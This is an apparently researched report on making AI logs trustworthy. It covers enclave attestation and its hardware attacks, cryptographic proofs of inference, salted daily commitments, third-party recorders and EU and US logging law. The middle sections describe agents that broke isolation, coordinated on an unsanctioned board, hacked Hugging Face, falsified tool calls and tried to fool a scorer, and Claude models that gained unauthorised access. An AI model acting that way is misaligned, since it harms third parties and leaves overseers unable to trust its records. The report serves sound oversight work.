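Meta built a comparable system to summarise WhatsApp messages, using AMD processors and Nvidia graphics processors. Users' phones check the servers' software against a log run by another company, currently Cloudflare. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a pre-launch audit that found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. Four of the issues show how a report can be valid while the system behind it is not secure.

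| Weakness | What an attacker could have done | Meta's remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The server loaded some settings after the measurement | Use a setting to load malicious code without changing the measurement | Strict limits on what the settings can contain |
| The measurement left out tables that describe the machine's hardware | Invent a device with access to protected memory | A start-up program that verifies the tables |
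| Phones believed the firmware's own statement of its version | Pass off old, vulnerable firmware as up to date | A check against AMD's signed certificate |
| Reports contained nothing unique to the connection | Steal one report and its keys, then impersonate the server indefinitely | A random number from the phone in every report |

Meta fully resolved 16 issues before launch and partly addressed four. It did not fix the other eight, which were all low severity or informational, and explained why. Trail of Bits considers the issues to be flaws in the implementation rather than the basic idea, but expects other systems to repeat them.

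The insurer could exploit the first weakness especially easily. If the recorder read a settings file that the measurement did not cover, the insurer could add one line to make it skip refusals, and the regulator would still see the same measurement, 4d1f. The measurement should therefore cover every setting that affects what the recorder logs.

The auditors also found it hard to reproduce Meta's builds completely. This matters because a measurement identifies the finished build, while people usually inspect the source code. Unless the regulator can compile that source into exactly the same bytes, the software that ran may have been built from different code.

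Google verifies its own attestations in Private AI Compute. A central system checks the reports and issues tokens that Google's other servers accept. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, reviewed the system for the security firm NCC Group over 100 person-days and concluded that it protects users well against a rogue employee, but that Google as an organisation could still issue false tokens and extract data. Google said it planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence. If the insurer verified its own recorder's reports in the same way, the checks would restrain the claims manager but not the insurer.

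### When the suspect owns the hardware

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on protected hardware that each place a small device between a server's memory and its motherboard. KU Leuven says its team's device for the Battering RAM attack cost less than 50 euros and could extract sensitive information from protected cloud servers. SecurityWeek reports that WireTap obtained a secret attestation key from an Intel machine that still counted as fully trusted. According to *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025), both attacks worked only on older DDR4 memory, but TEE.fail, the last of the three, also works on DDR5.

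Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built their equipment from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. With a stolen Intel attestation key, they could sign a report for software that ran with no protection. They also passed Nvidia's attestation check while running workloads outside the protected area. On a recent AMD processor, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine. The insurer's recorder would be a program of this kind.

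The chip makers do not plan to fix this. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that physical attacks are out of scope for its technology. SecurityWeek reports that the makers responded to Battering RAM in much the same way. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated that no update can change how its current processors encrypt memory. They trace the problem largely to server chips always encrypting the same data in the same place to the same text, which lets an eavesdropper recognise repeats. Chip makers accepted this weakness, which earlier chips for personal computers did not have, so that they could encrypt up to 1 terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

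The makers' position is reasonable for a customer who rents a server and trusts the cloud company to guard the building. It is much less reassuring here, because an insurer with its own servers has both the physical access and the control of the operating system that TEE.fail requires.

Chuang and colleagues report that some operators now verify that a processor is in a secure cloud data centre, or accept only particular processors known to be in safe places. If the insurer's regulator required the recorder to run at an independent cloud company, and accepted reports only from processors on that company's list, the insurer would need an accomplice at the company.

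Checkpoints limit the damage if the hardware fails. If the regulator saved the recorder's public key in October, a report forged in January cannot attach a different key to November's log. An insurer that extracts the original private key can sign false entries from then on, but it can't change entries that outside witnesses already cover.

Some attacks do not need physical access. The blog Unmitigated Risk lists the 2023 CacheWarp attack as the first software attack to defeat the integrity protection of AMD's technology. In February 2025 Google disclosed a weakness that let attackers load malicious low-level code onto AMD processors. The regulator therefore needs to set a minimum firmware version and raise it when chipmakers fix such flaws.

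### Attesting the model

The insurer suspects the developer has served a cheaper model since October. Attestation could settle this if the developer ran the model in a protected area and sent a report containing the model's hash with each reply. But the insurer cannot arrange this alone, because the model runs on the developer's machines. *VET Your Agent* (2025) compares protected hardware, cryptographic proofs and repeated execution by several parties, and finds none of them sufficient for today's agents that call a model over the internet.

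Schnabl and colleagues show how a cooperative developer could prove which model it is running. An auditor loads test questions and the developer loads its model into a protected area of the hardware, where neither can see the other's material. The hardware then signs a statement that links the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions to the score. Later, users can get a signed statement with each reply, showing that the reply came from the model with that score.

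Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran a compressed model with 8 billion parameters on ordinary processors and produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor without protection. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on similar processors without protection and $0.12 on the graphics processor. Most of the gap therefore comes from not using graphics processors, and they expect protected graphics processors could cut the total overhead to about fivefold. *PAL*M* (2026) extends this kind of attestation to other properties of large models, such as how a developer trained them, and handles datasets too large for protected memory.

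### Proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof can show that a reply came from a particular model without requiring anyone to trust a chip. The developer first publishes a commitment, which is a fingerprint of the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). For each reply, the developer then proves that running those weights on the input produces that reply, without revealing the weights.

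To prove which software wrote the log, the developer expresses the model's calculations as equations over whole numbers modulo a prime. Most of these are long sums, because multiplying matrices means adding up many products. A method called sumcheck lets a verifier test a claimed total without adding up all the terms. In each round, the verifier picks a random number and the developer sends a small polynomial. If the claimed total is false, the developer's answers will almost certainly be inconsistent. A sum of 2^n terms takes n rounds, so a billion terms need only about 30. This makes checking quick, but the developer still has to process every term.

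*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) collects the overheads reported for various systems. The last column of the table gives the estimated number of machines that would have to run around the clock if each of the insurer's 10,000 daily actions involved 2,048 tokens.

| System | Model size | Reported speed of proving | Machines for the insurer's agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
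| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens, on one graphics processor | About 93 |
| DeepProve | 270 million | 86 tokens a minute, on one server without a graphics processor | About 165 |
| Attestable | 31 billion | 53 tokens a second, on one newer graphics processor | About 5 |

These figures are rough because the hardware, models and kind of work proved all differ. The last figure would make routine proofs affordable for many companies. However, noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* notes that, as of 12 August, Attestable had not disclosed its proof system or released anything that would let others repeat the test. Until it does, outsiders cannot judge whether a false proof could pass.

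Spot checks take even less computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the developer commits to all the intermediate values of a calculation and then reveals only those along a path through the network. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full proof with zkLLM took 388 seconds. The spot-check proof is larger, at about 3.4 megabytes compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM, and a single check can miss an error elsewhere in the network.

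Xia and colleagues also suggest committing to every computation when it runs and proving only some of them later. This would suit the insurer, which needs proofs mainly for disputed claims. At zkLLM's speed, a proof for one claim would take about 13 minutes, and proofs for a random sample of 300 would take 67 hours on a single processor. The developer would have to keep the inputs until the proofs were made, which conflicts with deleting members' medical details after 30 days.

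A proof shows only that the provider ran the model it committed to. Xia and colleagues describe an attack in which a provider keeps a large model's structure but chooses weights that reduce the computation to that of a much smaller model. The proof still verifies because the provider committed to those weights. The insurer therefore needs evidence that the committed model is the one it tested before signing the contract. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) adds that a model can correctly compute a false statement. If the agent wrongly reports that an invoice lacks a signature, the proof will confirm only that the model produced that report.

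Proofs also cannot show that every output reached the log. The developer can answer a request without generating a proof, and the insurer can act on the answer without recording it. To find missing outputs, someone still has to compare the log with letters, payments or the provider's list of calls.

### Whom one trusts instead

With attestation, the regulator no longer has to trust the insurer about which recorder ran, but does have to trust the chip maker. A dishonest maker could certify a chip that does not exist, or build one that signs whatever its owner wants. Anderson and colleagues note that whoever builds the hardware can always extract the data it processes. The regulator also relies on whoever guards the server and whoever has inspected the published code.

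The chip maker is still better to trust than the insurer, since it gains nothing from a refused knee scan and would risk much of its business by forging reports. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same work on several makers' hardware, so that each party can choose which attestation to trust. This makes forgery harder, but it also makes leaks easier because a flaw in any one chip could expose members' diagnoses. Their prototype ran on Amazon's cloud, where Amazon supplies both the protected hardware and the building that houses it. An insurer that rents such a server should get a second attestation from an unrelated maker, or the regulator will depend on one company for both.

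## When the developer holds all the records

If the insurer falsifies its log, the developer's stored copies can expose it, because the developer is a separate company with its own servers. When the developer is the suspect, those copies are themselves in doubt. The amount of other evidence depends on what the developer was using the model for.

### Supplier, operator and internal user

The insurer suspects the developer of serving a cheaper model since October. As a customer, the insurer has its own log of every request and reply, so the developer cannot later rewrite the record of its answers. The log doesn't show which model produced them, but the insurer could resubmit the same 200 old claims every week and compare the decisions with September's. A sudden change would justify questioning the developer, although an ordinary update could also cause it.

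A developer that runs its own assistant deals directly with users, who rarely keep records. The developer's servers store the chat history, and the app displays whatever those servers send. Unless a user exports or photographs a conversation, the developer has the only copy.

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut. Her estate sued OpenAI for wrongful death that December, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his paranoid delusions about her. The complaint draws on videos Soelberg had posted online of some of his conversations, and alleges that OpenAI declined to give the estate the full chat history. Adams had not used ChatGPT herself, so she had no account to export a copy from. The videos are a second record, but Soelberg chose what to film, and they can't show what ChatGPT told him in conversations he didn't post. A company may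 have good reason to hesitate before releasing a dead user's private conversations. But even if a court orders OpenAI to produce them, the estate will have little besides the videos to check them against.

When a developer's staff run an unreleased model on the developer's own machines, no outsider sends the requests or receives the replies.

| Position of the developer | Who else may have records | What they can show | What they miss |
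| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supplier to another company | The deploying company; a cloud company, if it runs the model | Requests and replies | Which model answered, unless the cloud company recorded it |
| Operator of its own assistant | Users; services the assistant contacted | Saved conversations; visits and messages | Conversations that nobody saved |
| Internal user of an unreleased model | Cloud, network and power companies; third parties the agent reached | Machines rented, addresses contacted, electricity used; traces on the third party's servers | The agent's instructions and reasoning, and anything it did inside the developer's systems |

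Power records are too coarse to reveal most incidents. If a server that draws 10 kilowatts can run 50 agents at once, which is only a guess, then 1,200 agents would need 240 kilowatts. That is 0.24% of the power of a 100-megawatt data centre, and nobody would notice it on a meter. Network records are more useful because they can show that a supposedly isolated machine contacted an outside address. But a developer that owns its data centres may hold many of these records too. Whoever the agent affected usually has the best remaining evidence.

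### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, when they hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 joined the attack. Around 95% ran on an unreleased research model.

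Hugging Face's own records provided evidence that did not depend on OpenAI. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face's forensic analysis counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, and that it had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. OpenAI had seen parts of the activity earlier, but for weeks it held records of the problem without understanding them. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) describes how one internal team noticed an agent using a message board in late May, another found related evidence on 27 June, and an outage on the board triggered a security incident on 5 July.

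The table lists who held what when METR and Redwood arrived.

| Record | Holder | What the investigators received |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents' transcripts, including their written reasoning | OpenAI | About 285 at first; about 1,300 by the third visit |
| Message-board entries | OpenAI | About 1.2 million, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files |
| Logs of OpenAI's infrastructure | OpenAI | No direct access, but OpenAI supplied further datasets on request |
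| The unreleased model | OpenAI | No access |
| Logs of the attacked servers | Hugging Face | Its published timeline |

OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could therefore read what it had done but not run it again to see whether it would repeat the behaviour.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. They planned to spend two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back in early and mid-August, and they spent six days there in all. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They took no payment, but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the data.

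OpenAI chose 26 June to 13 July as the period to investigate. Fortune (2026) gives it as 7 to 13 July, possibly because almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI's chosen period left out the message boards that agents had used in training since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after 13 July. The investigation also did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its handling of the incident.

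OpenAI gave reasons for both dates. It said that a model first gained administrator access to the system behind the message board on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July. The investigators could partly confirm the second date, because Hugging Face reported cutting off access that day and the transcripts were consistent with that. Confirming the first date was outside the scope of the investigation.

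The investigators received the fuller data only for their third visit. OpenAI had assembled the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, so they could easily leave out what led up to the attack. The investigators asked how OpenAI had built the dataset, then noted in a second draft that it was incomplete. OpenAI responded with 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had, which it found by simply searching for the message board's name. Greenblatt, whom Jackson and Ford quote, wrote that the team's understanding "shifted greatly" on that last visit. If the investigation had ended on 31 July as planned, its account of what the agents were trying to do would have been quite different.

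Even in six days, the team could read almost none of the transcripts directly. Most were very long, often many millions of tokens. If they averaged only two million, one person working full time would need more than 60 years to read them. The team delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. These analysis agents made mistakes that the team sometimes missed for a while, including inventing differences between two datasets. The team didn't catch Sol lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed.

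Jackson and Ford object that OpenAI decided who the investigators were and what they saw. The report lends some support to this concern. OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms, and the investigators acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions and describe OpenAI as forthcoming. That description is compatible with the objection, since OpenAI's staff may have answered every question honestly under an agreement that excluded the most awkward ones.

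OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* is the company's own account. OpenAI engaged outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. METR did not see the report before publication and did not check its claims.

A court might get access to more of the records. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI on 29 September. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". If the case reaches the stage where the parties exchange evidence, the group could ask for logs from May or late July, which METR had no right to see.

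### Whether the transcripts could be trusted

OpenAI told the investigators that the transcripts were unredacted, and they noticed no evidence otherwise. Apart from Hugging Face's timeline, the investigators had little from outside OpenAI to compare the transcripts with.

The agents themselves had been tampering with the record. Many wanted to fool an automated scorer that they believed would read their transcripts, and at least 20% expressed clear interest in altering them. The investigators found falsified tool calls, where the transcript shows one command but the agent ran another, in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the examples they found were small, obvious tests. They could not rule out subtler falsification designed to be harder to detect, but they would have expected to see some intermediate cases if it had occurred.

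Agents could also have changed the message board before OpenAI copied its contents on 20 July. By 19 July, they had administrator rights over the machines that hosted it. The investigators consider it unlikely that agents altered much, because the attempts they saw had failed and the agents had little reason to try. However, the investigators had no transcripts from the days when those rights would have made tampering easier.

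To test completeness, the team drew 100 random messages from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the board's activity and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. Comparing the two records is a good check on the agents, which would have had to alter both consistently, but a much weaker check on OpenAI, which supplied both.

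### What Anthropic found in its own records

Anthropic has had similar trouble finding incidents in its own transcripts. In July it scanned roughly 141,000 of them and found three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this scan relied on a search by AI agents, which missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across the missing transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January, while assembling files for METR in August. Preparing the files for an outsider exposed the gap before METR had read them.

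Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Claude's review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

A third party can hold evidence of an agent's actions without knowing that an agent was involved. If an agent submitted a made-up tip through a police website and the police filed it as spam, they would have a copy but little reason to look at it again until the developer found the matching transcript and told them. Anthropic reports that it has notified everyone affected by the four incidents.

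### Terms on veto and redaction

METR carried out three reviews of Anthropic in October and November 2026, on different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also drew on other private data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most ambitious of the three, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

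| Review | Access | Anthropic's rights over the text | What Anthropic removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misalignment, 20 October | The internal risk report | To veto publication or redact any part | Nothing; METR made minor changes after feedback |
| Automated research, 5 November | The private risk report and extensive other data | To redact non-public information | METR describes every redaction that mattered to its conclusions |
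| Research acceleration, 5 November | Internal data and interviews | To redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

For the two November reviews, METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether any finding depended significantly on it. That right is valuable because it lets the public know that evidence is missing. Readers know from these disclosures that they cannot check most of the case for METR's main conclusion. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

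For the November assessment, a METR team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time employees spent eleven weeks at the company and conducted about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is nearly 140 person-days, compared with 18 at OpenAI, where three people spent six days.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public in August with what it wrote internally. In the public report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public wording was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was to two, and only someone with access to both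 versions could point that out.

### Resident examiners

An examiner who works inside the developer can choose which records to look at instead of waiting for a dataset. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

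Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the idea to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, while a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. METR also accepts free use of the models it evaluates and acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. SE Gyges suggests that a research grant to METR was an indirect payment from funders who invested in Anthropic, but admits having no proof that the grant was arranged that way.

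The examiners' lack of authority seems the most serious problem. More staff and stricter conflict-of-interest rules could fix the others, but examiners who can be dismissed for asking too much have a reason to hold back. The arrangement should at least require the developer to announce publicly when it ends or restricts access, and let the examiners explain why.

Six examiners can't read 481 million transcripts, so they would do better to test the logging system. They could run a harmless agent of their own at a random time, without telling the staff who manage the logs, and check the next day for a complete record. If 300 such runs over a year were all recorded in full, the logging probably misses less than 1% of similar runs. Examiners can also look for ways to evade the monitoring. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking a subset of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security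 systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

If the few people who run the log store have falsified it, examiners with employee-like access see the same false version that ordinary employees see. To detect the falsification, the examiners need a record that those few people cannot rewrite.

### A recorder run by a third party

The developer could let another company run the recorder, which would give internal use the outside party it lacks. All traffic between the developer's internal agents and the model would pass through a relay that this company controls, and traffic between the agents' tools and the rest of the network would pass through a second relay. Storage need not be a serious obstacle. If each of 481 million transcripts took up 2 megabytes (again a guess), storing them all would cost about $19,000 a month at the cloud price used earlier for the insurer.

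A bigger problem is that the recording company would hold the developer's secrets. The relay could encrypt each day's records under a fresh key, split the key into three shares so that any two recover it, and then erase the key. The developer, the recording company and an outside custodian would each keep one share. The developer could not block access alone, and a thief who broke into the recording company would get only encrypted files and one share, which is not enough to decrypt them. The relay would still handle the text before encryption, so the developer would want to inspect its software and have the hardware attest which version is running.

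The relay should encrypt the records. If the developer encrypted them before handing them over, it could supply meaningless data and nobody would know until someone tried to decrypt it.

The recording company also has to establish that no model runs outside its relays. The developer controls the buildings, the machines and the model's files, so it could start another copy on servers the relays don't reach. Records of chips bought and machines rented would limit how much it could hide, but a few dozen servers could go unnoticed among many thousands. A third-party recorder therefore protects well against a developer that later wants to change the records, but less well against one that planned the concealment in advance.

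### Daily commitments

The cheapest remedy leaves the records with the developer and prevents only their replacement. Each day the developer lodges a commitment with outside witnesses. A commitment is a fingerprint that reveals nothing about a record now but lets anyone check later that the record has not changed. For a transcript x, the developer picks a random number s, called a salt, and computes

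C = H(s, x)

where H is a hash function. It lodges C and keeps s and x to itself. To open the commitment, it reveals both, and the examiner hashes them and compares the result with C.

The salt is needed because an ordinary hash doesn't hide a short or predictable record. Suppose the record states only which model handled claim 88-2041, and there are 20 possible models. Anyone with the hash could hash all 20 possible records and see which one matches. With a secret salt of 32 random bytes, they would have to try each model with up to 2^256 salts, which is impossible in practice.

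To substitute a false transcript later, the developer would need a different pair of salt and transcript that gives the same C. A sound hash function makes this infeasible, even though the developer also chooses the original pair and could start searching before lodging anything. The salt also needs a fixed length. Otherwise the developer could move the boundary between salt and transcript, changing salt "71" and transcript "2 files deleted" into salt "7" and transcript "12 files deleted".

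For a developer with a million agent sessions a day, the procedure could work as follows:

1. At midnight UTC, the developer gives each session's transcript its own salt and hashes the two together.
2. It combines the million results in a Merkle tree and sends the root and the number of sessions to the witnesses.
3. Months later, an examiner asks for session 512,004 of 8 July.
4. The developer hands over that transcript, its salt and 20 other hashes from the tree, 640 bytes in all.
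5. The examiner recomputes the root and compares it with the one the witnesses hold.

Each session needs its own salt because a single salt for the whole day would stop protecting the other 999,999 transcripts as soon as the developer opened one. If an agent runs for several days, the developer needs to commit each day to that day's actions. The developer can also divide a transcript into parts with separate salts, then open the tool calls while withholding details of how it trained the model. The examiner would see that a part was missing and could check it later if a court ordered its release.

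If OpenAI had lodged such commitments in July, METR could have checked whether each transcript had changed since that day. OpenAI didn't work out what was happening until about a week after the attack on 11 July. By then it would have lodged the commitments for the important days, before anyone at the company had a reason to falsify them. The agents did have a reason, but they would have had to change a stored transcript before midnight. A commitment would not have exposed the falsified tool calls, which were already false when the transcript recorded them.

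The developer can still leave sessions out of the tree, refuse to open a commitment, or say that it has lost the salt. A refusal proves nothing, but it is visible, because the witnesses can show that the developer once claimed to have the record. The examiner should choose which sessions to open, because the developer could open a thousand harmless ones and call them representative.

In the Soelberg case, a cryptographic commitment made in August 2025 would have let a court check that any conversations OpenAI later produced had not changed since that month, but it would not have given Adams's estate the conversations. OpenAI could also sign every reply, which would make it hard for the company to disown a conversation that a user had exported.

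Commitments could also make redactions easier to accept. METR could publish a salted fingerprint of its complete November assessment alongside the redacted text. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report. If Congress did so, or if Anthropic released the evidence in 2030, anyone could use the fingerprint to confirm that the material was what METR had seen.

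### Security and secrecy

Developers have good reasons not to publish their logs. Anthropic points out that some information could help malicious actors, and that details of computing power and training are commercially sensitive. A transcript of a successful hack may contain working attack methods, stolen passwords and the names of other victims. A model's written reasoning can also reveal how the developer trained it. OpenAI let METR quote only thirty passages of raw reasoning, though the private report had more than a hundred.

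Outsiders can't easily tell whether a particular redaction is justified. OpenAI even removed half of the name that one agent had given itself, citing intellectual property. There may be a sound reason for this, but the company decides what is secret even when a passage would embarrass it. A neutral referee who had signed a confidentiality agreement could settle such disputes, but would probably need technical help to do it well.

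The case for secrecy is weaker when a developer shows records only to a few people who keep them confidential. Each extra reader increases the risk of a leak, and embedded examiners learn things that a competitor would pay for. But companies already accept this risk with thousands of employees, and an outside reviewer can take similar precautions. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

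A third-party recorder adds a more serious risk because it would hold years of transcripts from the most capable models in one place. Splitting the key reduces that risk but doesn't remove it, because an attacker who controlled the relay could read everything that passed through from then on. Third-party recording could reasonably begin with the uses where an unlogged action could do the most harm, such as cybersecurity tests and agents that can change the developer's own infrastructure.

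Developers have little reason to object to salted commitments on grounds of secrecy, since the witnesses receive only a fingerprint and a count. As at the insurer, the count hints at how busy the agents are, so the developer might reasonably ask the witnesses to keep it confidential. To protect personal data, the developer can erase a conversation at a user's request by destroying both the text and its random salt. Nobody can then use the remaining fingerprint to test guesses about what the conversation contained.

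## What regulators can demand and check

METR and Redwood saw the records that OpenAI agreed to show them. A regulator can demand records whether or not the company agrees, and can fine it for refusing. This power matters most against the deploying company and the developer, because each controls its own log. But the laws on AI logs so far mostly deal with missing logs and do little about false ones.

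### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act explicitly requires logs only for "high-risk" systems, which are those with listed uses such as hiring or credit scoring (Annex III) or those in regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I). Under *Article 12*, as reproduced by the European Commission, these systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people spot risks and monitor the system in use. The article specifies what the logs must contain for only one use, remote biometric identification such as face recognition.

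AGORA's *EU AI Act* reproduces the original text of the act, which contains the other duties. The act defines a provider as whoever develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name.

| Article | Who has the duty | Duty | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | Provider | Build a system that can record events automatically | Lists no contents for most uses |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs for at least six months | Only logs under its control |
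| 21 | Provider | Give an authority access to the logs on a reasoned request | Only logs under its control |
| 26(6) | Deploying company | Keep the logs for at least six months | Only logs under its control |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents, normally within 15 days | Somebody has to notice the incident |

None of these articles requires a seal, an outside checkpoint or a second record. Zhao adds that Article 12 does not specify who must write the records. The insurer could therefore comply by keeping the records in a plain text file that its own administrators can edit.

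The phrase "under their control" also leaves a gap. If the insurer's harness keeps only hashes and the model provider deletes the text after answering, neither company controls a log of what the model read. An insurer that built its own claims agent would probably count as both provider and deploying company. If the insurer bought the agent from a vendor, Article 21 would not apply to it, but it would still have to cooperate with the authorities, which have general powers to demand documents.

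Six months is short for a dispute, because the insurer could delete its log of a 12 November refusal on 12 May, before many members would have found a lawyer. The act requires companies to keep some paperwork, such as certificates and declarations of conformity, for ten years. Storing ten years of the insurer's full logs would cost about $37 a month at the cloud price used earlier, so cost does not explain the shorter period for logs. Financial institutions, which for this purpose include insurers, keep logs under financial services law, which may require longer periods.

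It is also doubtful that the claims agent is high-risk. Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but does not mention claims handling. It does cover decisions by or for public authorities on benefits and healthcare services, so an agent at a public health insurer would be more likely to be high-risk.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed most of these duties because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 12, 19, 21 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. Systems in service before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An agent that enters service on 1 December 2027 could therefore be exempt for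 years. Replacing the model behind it may well count as a significant change, but the regulation doesn't settle that.

Article 73 was not postponed and has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it has little to apply to because the rules that make a system high-risk were postponed. Once it takes full effect, providers will have to report a death within 10 days and a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days. Until they have informed the authorities, they must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation. This is the closest the act comes to protecting evidence, but it protects the system rather than its log. One wrongly refused knee scan would probably not count as a serious incident, because the definition requires serious harm to health or a breach of fundamental-rights law.

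The amending regulation also gives the European Commission's AI Office stronger powers over companies that develop both a model and the system built on it, such as a developer with its own assistant. The office can order such a company to retain data, enter its premises, copy its records and lock them away during an inspection. It can also appoint outside experts and fine the company for a misleading answer. The office has five years from an infringement to impose a fine, but the company is only required to keep its logs for six months, so an early retention order is more useful than a thorough inspection in the fourth year. The office does not have these powers over the insurer, which national authorities supervise.

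### Standards still in draft

A company that follows a European standard adopted for the AI Act is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement, so the logging standard may have more practical effect than Article 12. That standard, prEN 18229-1, was still awaiting approval in late September, according to Zhao. Its international counterpart, ISO/IEC 24970, had been at the final-draft stage since 28 August. A regulator can't yet assume that either will require more than Article 12 does.

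In September, an IETF working group published AIMS, a stricter draft on managing the identity of AI agents. It states that "audit records MUST be tamper-evident". Under the draft, a confirmation in the agent's own chat window does not count as authorisation by itself. But a "MUST" in such a draft binds only those who choose to implement it and creates no legal duty. The seven fields that the draft requires as a minimum in audit records include the action requested but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. The insurer could meet this requirement with a log that records a payment but not who received it.

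Zhao proposes that standards name a second writer for every kind of consequential action and require companies to routinely compare the two records. This would fill the largest gap in both the AI Act and AIMS.

Companies should be wary of log formats sold as ready for the AI Act. Sharif's draft format states that Article 12(2) requires logs to conform to recognised standards. The Commission's 2021 proposal included a similar requirement, but the final article does not.

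### American state laws

California, New York and Illinois regulate the developers of the most capable models. These developers' main duties concern safety plans, incidents and audits, and logs matter only as supporting evidence.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law does not require them to log what a model did. A developer that redacts a published document must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted information for five years. Publishing a salted commitment to that information on the same day as the document would make the retention duty much easier to check.

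Under SB 53, critical incidents include cases where a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that falsified its own log could meet that definition, but the developer would find out only if it also had a record the agent had not written.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, but lawmakers later brought the act closer to California's law. The 72-hour limit is less useful if a developer does not understand its own records, and OpenAI did not understand its records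 for weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

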